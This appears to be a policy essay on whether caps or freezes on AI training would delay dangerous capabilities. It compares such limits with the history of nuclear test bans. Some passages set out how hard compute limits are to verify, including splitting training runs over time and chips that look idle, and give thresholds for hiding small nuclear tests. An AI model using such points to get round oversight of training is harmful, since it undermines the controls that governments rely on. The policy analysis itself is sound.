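The race for chips would also continue under an agreement that limited only training, since a country with more chips can run more agents and could pull ahead faster if the limit ended. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, but Bessent told reporters that they had ordered few while China builds up its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind.

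## What delay is worth while capability spreads below the frontier

The value of a delay depends on how fast developers behind the frontier catch up and on what else improves in the meantime. Their computing power affects how soon they can copy what the leaders have done.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for this task about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

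Their model combines the two:

performance = A(H(money))

H measures how many arithmetic operations a given sum buys, and A measures how much performance those operations yield. Both improve every year. Reaching a given level of performance therefore takes less money each year, so more developers reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders usually reach each new level first. By the time a university group can afford to train a model with some dangerous ability, a frontier company has had that ability for years and has since developed others.

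Published weights speed up the spread of capability below the frontier. People who could never have paid for the training run can download the resulting model, so the lag behind the frontier is now only months.

Leading developers' advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing on that task. A limit on training compute would also shrink the advantage, because the leaders could no longer spend their extra money on larger runs.

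Some dangerous abilities may not need large training runs. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people make biological weapons.

### Toner's two kinds of target

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the same pattern to criticise plans for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She separates policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Governments can find the enormous clusters that frontier models need, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so they have to watch more and more people to contain it.

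Toner compares the spread of AI capability to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes public, to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, alongside efforts to control the spread. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Governments and companies can delay the capability's spread for a limited time, or researchers can forecast it sooner so that preparation starts earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that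 help novices make known pathogens.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, because someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking without warning. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, since people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

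### What a freeze postpones

Suppose public models lag the frontier by four months, and an agreement freezes the frontier from January 2027 to January 2029. The table shows when public models would reach three capabilities if the freeze stopped all progress beyond the limit.

| When closed models reach the capability without a limit | Public models, no limit | Public models, frontier frozen | Public models, cap below their present level |
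|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Already public | Already public | Already public |
| November 2026 | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| July 2027 | November 2027 | November 2029 | November 2029 |

The freeze delays a harm by two years if it requires a model stronger than today's closed ones, but it doesn't delay harms that those models already make possible. A cap below the level of public models delays both kinds.

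The freeze gives defenders two more years, but it doesn't lengthen the adaptation buffer in Toner's sense, because closed models also get the new capability two years late. It may even shorten the buffer, because public models would have drawn level by May 2027 and the leaders would have to build a new head start when the limit ended. Defenders would also know less about what was coming, because they couldn't test the next models during the freeze, whereas Mozilla could prepare for better hacking models by using one. That is less of a problem for measures that help against many different threats, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

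All of this assumes the freeze binds everyone who could reach the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, they expected a developer in a third country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### When methods keep improving

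If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, so a cap on compute only slows progress.

Without a limit, training compute grows while methods improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A cap on training compute cuts that growth to threefold a year.

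The next table shows how long developers would take to train a model that, with today's methods, needs more compute than the cap allows. The last column assumes that restrictions on research slow the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Compute needed today, relative to the cap | No limit | Cap only | Cap and slower research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 1 year | 2.7 years |
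| 10 times | 11 months | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 100 times | 22 months | 4.2 years | 11 years |

A cap that leaves research alone therefore cuts the rate of progress to a little under half, as Tadepalli's figures also implied. It delays capabilities just above the capped level by months and distant ones by years. If AI is now speeding up improvements in methods, every figure in the second and third columns shrinks. The last column is the most speculative, because nobody has tried to slow a whole field by a chosen amount.

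A cap below the public level adds time before any of this begins. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^24 with unrestricted research, developers would need 15 to 18 months just to train new models as good as these two. Until then, a new base model trained within the cap would be worse than one anyone could download.

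A government could also lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using broad tests of models' abilities. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier ones had needed, the panel would tighten the cap. But the panel would learn of a better method only after someone had used it. If the developer had published the weights, the new cap would come too late for that model.

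### Slowing the developers behind

Governments can lengthen the lag directly by slowing the developers who publish weights. On 19 November 2026 the United States moved in this direction with a rule on the American chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users.

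BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions. BIS doesn't mention open-weight models, but the rule may affect them more than anything else has this year.

Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If each new Kimi model is two months behind the frontier at release, as K3.1 Pro was by Raschka's count, then with six months between releases the lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. With a year between releases, it ranges from two to fourteen months and averages eight. The average lag of open-weight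 models would rise by less than these three months if other developers released stronger ones between Kimi releases, and by more if each new Kimi also came out further behind.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times. The new rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion weights and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, the chip shortage has helped produce a model that more people can afford to run.

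Toner thinks chip controls cannot stop someone who has eight chips in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to reduce the number of organisations that can build the largest clusters. The rule is a control of the second kind. It would also make a frontier freeze more useful, because Chinese developers working at half speed would need eight months to catch up instead of four. It would not slow American open-weight developers such as Amazon.

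### What happens when a limit ends

Critics of training limits warn that companies would keep collecting chips and better methods while a limit lasted, and could use them all at once when it ended. They call this an overhang.

By a rough calculation, the computing power of the world's AI chips would grow almost sevenfold over a two-year freeze if it kept last year's pace, and better methods would make that computing power nine times as effective. The first runs after the freeze could then be about 60 times as large in effective terms as the last ones before it, which is about 20 months of progress at the normal pace of 12-fold a year. Capabilities due in the first weeks of the freeze would still arrive nearly two years late, but those due at its end would be only about four months late. This is close to the worst case, since companies would need time to learn how to train at the new scale.

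Nick Bostrom thinks a jump in capability after a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would not have had the chance to adapt to the models in between. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes this in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, and then nobody can govern those models.

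The drafters of a limit can reduce the overhang. If restrictions stopped methods from improving, the jump would fall to about sevenfold, or nine months of normal progress. Quotas on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their measures, would address the rest of the jump. A government could also lift the limit in steps, as pacing does from the start. These measures all make the agreement stricter or longer, so they won't appeal to people who oppose a pause for other reasons.

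Other critics expect the opposite of an overhang. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances so fast only because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would probably end their enthusiasm. Progress would then depend on chips getting cheaper. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues report, a tenfold increase in computing on a constant budget would take six to seven years, compared with about 20 months at the recent growth rate of the largest training runs. wolajacy considers that a disaster, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, but someone at MIRI could welcome the same outcome.

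Chips can't pile up if nobody buys them, so the overhang and investment objections can't both apply in full. Which is closer to the truth depends on how much companies can earn from existing models. Growing demand for agents suggests that companies would keep buying chips for some time.

A pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes, which governments may lift only if the bans become impossible to enforce. The paper argues that there is a considerable chance an AI pause would follow the same pattern. This is a weaker objection to Amodei's waits of a few weeks or months than to a treaty that might last decades.

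Bostrom also mentions the risk that people might see no benefit from an early pause and refuse to pause again when it was more important. *AI pause the case for ASAP* replies that having paused once is at least as likely to make people more willing to do it again, and that nobody can stop the industry at the exact moment of danger.

### The price of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so delaying it would mean more people die before it arrives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as many writers do.

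In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

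Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

wait = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk if someone launched today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is the best choice under the model.

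| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.8 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is most worthwhile when safety research makes moderate progress. If it makes very little, people die during the wait while safety barely improves, and if progress is very fast, a short wait is enough.

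In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly.

The results follow from the model counting only people alive now, which leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Bostrom argued in 2003 that counting future generations can make even very long delays worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. He writes in the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse that view too, but set it aside because of the length. In the discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the right view all things considered.

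Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The model also assumes that medicine would barely advance without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this assumption matters a great deal. If people expected other research to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A halt like MIRI's also wouldn't stop all medical use of AI, since researchers could keep using today's models and biologists could keep training small specialised ones. Even a successful superintelligence would need time to test and manufacture its treatments, so a year's delay would probably cause fewer than 62 million deaths.

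How much a delay achieves also depends on what companies do with it. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the companies whose leaders welcomed Amodei's first essay released stronger models within weeks. In Bostrom's formula, a delay gains little unless safety research speeds up.

Public weights complicate the late pause that Bostrom recommends. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer spends its own lead on safety and resumes when a competitor catches up. With public models three to seven months behind, that pause could last only months, at the short end of what his models recommend. Once somebody published weights as capable as the leader's, no developer could control when others deployed them. A longer pause would have to bind the followers too, and for this Bostrom suggests that the United States and China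 suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

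## What nuclear test bans achieved after the bomb had spread

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union then ended the pause with dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history. Critics who expect a pause in AI training to end in a sudden jump in capabilities could cite this.

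Countries signed treaties limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 1974 and 1996. These are the best-known cases of qualitative arms control, which limits how far countries can improve a weapon. Most other nuclear agreements limit how many weapons a country may own, or which countries may own any. A test ban doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon, so governments could agree on one even though four countries had the bomb by 1963. A training limit would likewise leave existing models in use and restrict only the next ones.

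### The partial bans of 1963 and 1974

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that winds carry around the world, had led the public to press for it. Negotiations had taken eight years, partly because compliance was hard to check, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but seismometers often couldn't distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty therefore left underground tests legal, provided that no debris crossed the testing country's border.

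The three countries moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. All the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the doctors' organisation IPPNW. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground. The United States used underground tests to develop the warheads for Minuteman III, a missile first deployed in 1970 that could send three warheads to separate targets.

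The Threshold Test Ban of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, or the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. That is about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

Part of the argument was about how to measure the size of an explosion. The National Research Council's 2012 report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives formulas for small explosions in two kinds of rock. In rock that carries seismic waves poorly, an explosion has to be about 2.5 times as large to give the same reading as in rock that carries them well. The American test site in Nevada has the first kind of rock, and the main Soviet site has the second. American analysts who judged Soviet tests by Nevada's standards therefore overestimated their size.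 In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the Soviet Union ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990.

The limit ended full-power tests of the largest bombs, but it was high enough that designers could test a large warhead at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. The American W88 warhead, which entered service at the end of the 1980s, has a yield of about 475 kilotons, three times the limit.

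### The 1996 ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. In its preamble, governments recognise that stopping all explosions helps disarmament by "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and "ending the development of ..." (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

The two verbs reflect a dispute. Thirteen countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Iran and Pakistan, had proposed that the ban "end" qualitative improvement, according to the Acronym Institute. The final text is weaker, and the treaty doesn't forbid countries from improving weapons by other means.

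The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But it cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology ratify it. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

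Countries have nevertheless mostly stopped testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests because other countries were testing. His energy secretary soon denied any such plans, and no American test had followed by late September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump had accused Russia and China of testing and that both deny it.

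Inspectors have no right to settle such accusations on site until the treaty takes effect. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries have been practising an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The headline quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, saying he worries when governments consider a return to nuclear testing.

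### What a country can build without testing

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was a simple design that the Americans had never tested. South Africa later built six weapons of a similar type without a nuclear test. The National Research Council concluded that a country with modest industry and enough uranium or plutonium could confidently build such a weapon without testing it, whether or not the test ban treaty was in force.

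Modern warheads are harder to develop without testing. A boosted weapon contains a little fusion fuel that makes its fission core more efficient. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to set off a second, usually much larger, stage. The National Research Council judged that a country could not rely on a modern two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons.

| What a country wants to build | Testing needed | Chance of hiding the tests |
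|---|---|---|
| Simple fission bomb | None | Nothing to hide |
| Copy of a design that another country has tested | Possibly none | Nothing to hide |
| Variation on its own tested designs | Usually none | Nothing to hide |
| Low-yield boosted or thermonuclear weapon | 1 to 10 kilotons | Small |
| Full-size thermonuclear weapon of a new type | More than 10 kilotons | None |

A cheat would have to keep each explosion very small. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the treaty's seismometers have about a 90% chance of detecting an ordinary explosion of 90 tons in hard rock, and about a 10% chance at 35 tons. Developing a weapon also takes several tests. If each has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two tests and 73% for three.

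A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity left by an earlier blast, and on seismometers it looked like 5.4 tons. Suitable cavities are hard to make, though, and the National Research Council thought nobody could credibly hide more than about a kiloton this way. It recommended more research on muffling. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for warheads, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions (NNSA 2026). According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026), the aim is to spot the kind of muffled test that China is accused of conducting.

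Explosions of less than a ton would probably escape detection, but the National Research Council could not identify any significant advantage in conducting them. Governments also disagree about whether such small explosions count as nuclear tests. During the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, American laboratories ran 46 experiments in which a tiny amount of material underwent fission. President Eisenhower said they weren't weapon tests because each released less energy than a pound of explosive. The 1996 treaty forbids nuclear explosions but doesn't give a technical definition of one.

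### Arsenals since the tests stopped

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It checks its warheads with computer models, data from more than 1,000 past tests, and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. In 2012 the National Research Council found that this worked better than experts had expected in 2002. The United States could recreate any type of weapon it had tested before.

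France finished its last series of tests in January 1996 and used it to validate what it called a "robust warhead". The French government expected to be unable to guarantee exact copies of its older warheads without testing, so it chose a design that tolerated small differences better. China also tested until a few weeks before the treaty was ready to sign. Governments that expect a ban have a reason to test before it starts, and AI companies would have a similar reason to rush their training runs if negotiations over a training limit lasted for years.

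Without tests, countries have kept building new missiles and submarines and could build more warheads. China is thought to have had fewer than 300 warheads in 2012 and to have more than 600 now. The National Research Council judged that Russia could very probably field new low-yield weapons based on old designs. But it thought neither Russia nor China was likely to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of its past tests without several explosions big enough to detect.

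The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025) also says that a country can design a new warhead on a computer, but that its generals can't be sure it will work.

The ban is probably not the only reason for the lack of new types. While the United States was still testing, it explored several advanced designs and dropped them, mainly because the armed forces had no need for them. It's hard to know how many countries would have developed such weapons after 1996 if testing had been legal.

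### India's objection

The treaty talks in Geneva required consensus, and they ended without it in August 1996 because India blocked the text. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it.

India argued that the ban froze an unequal order. The five recognised nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests, while India had carried out one. They would keep their weapons and laboratories, and could go on improving warheads by methods that only countries with a long record of tests could use well. India wanted them to commit to a timetable for getting rid of the weapons, but they refused. It also objected to a clause that required India to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. In 1998 India tested five more devices, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within weeks.

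Some American experts defend the ban for nearly the same reason India opposed it. Losey reports in *Experts* (2025) their argument that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

China objects to Amodei's plan on similar grounds, since he wants China to slow down and stay behind. But in 1996 China signed a treaty that left it with 45 tests against more than 1,000 American ones. It could accept this because it thought a small arsenal able to survive an attack was enough to deter anyone. A country that believed a slightly weaker AI was enough for its security might accept a training limit for the same reason. If its leaders thought a lead in AI could be decisive, they would probably refuse.

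### What carries over to a training limit

The parallel with AI is fairly close in outline. Simple fission bombs correspond to the models that anyone can already download, since neither test bans nor training limits can take them away. A multi-kiloton test corresponds to a very large training run, since both are conspicuous steps towards a more advanced system. Simulation corresponds to better training methods, which let developers make progress without such a large run.

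The test bans suggest that a limit can be useful even after the basic technology has spread. The 1996 treaty doesn't stop a country from building a simple bomb, but it makes a modern thermonuclear weapon much harder to get. Nobody justified the treaty by its effect on simple bombs. Similarly, a training limit could help prevent loss of control even if it did nothing about hacking with GLM-5.3.

The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that were easiest to see, so weapons designers moved underground and achieved much the same there. A limit on pre-training alone would probably push developers towards post-training in the same way. A cap just above today's largest training runs would leave most developers plenty of room, as the 150-kiloton limit did for weapons designers.

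### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between nuclear tests and training runs is how easily they can be detected. Other countries can measure the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion without crossing the border. A training run produces no such signal. At full speed, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban in about 12 days, and from outside they would look the same whether they were training a model or answering customers. Governments would have to send in inspectors or track the chips. In this respect, training is closer to underground testing in 1963, when the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

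A developer can also spread a training run over time by using half the chips for twice as long. A weapons program can't split up a ten-kiloton test in the same way, because a hundred 100-ton explosions don't show whether the large one would work.

The nuclear counterpart of tracking chips is controlling uranium and plutonium, which may be more important than the test bans. The National Research Council thought that the difficulty of getting these materials was at least as great a barrier to new nuclear powers as a test ban would be. But a bomb uses up its material, while a chip can train one model after another. Chips also have so many ordinary uses that governments can't treat all of them as suspect.

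Violating a limit on AI training would also have worse consequences than violating a test ban. A training run produces a finished model, while a nuclear test destroys the device and leaves the country with data that it still has to use to manufacture weapons. A country that cheats on a test ban usually has to test several times, with a growing risk of getting caught, whereas a single hidden training run might be enough.

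The finished model can then spread, as can warhead designs. The National Research Council warned that a country or group might build a weapon from a stolen or donated design without testing it. But the builder would still need the material, factories and skilled engineers, whereas a file of weights is already the finished product.

Large training runs also have stronger substitutes than nuclear tests do. Simulation mostly helps countries maintain and adjust designs they have already tested, so a test ban can remain effective even if weapons research is legal. A training limit that left research legal would weaken every year as methods improved.

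Training could also restart faster than nuclear testing. Once the 1996 treaty was in force, a country would have to give six months' notice to leave, and the National Research Council expected preparing a test to take longer than that. After a training halt, companies could switch their largest data centres from inference back to training within days.
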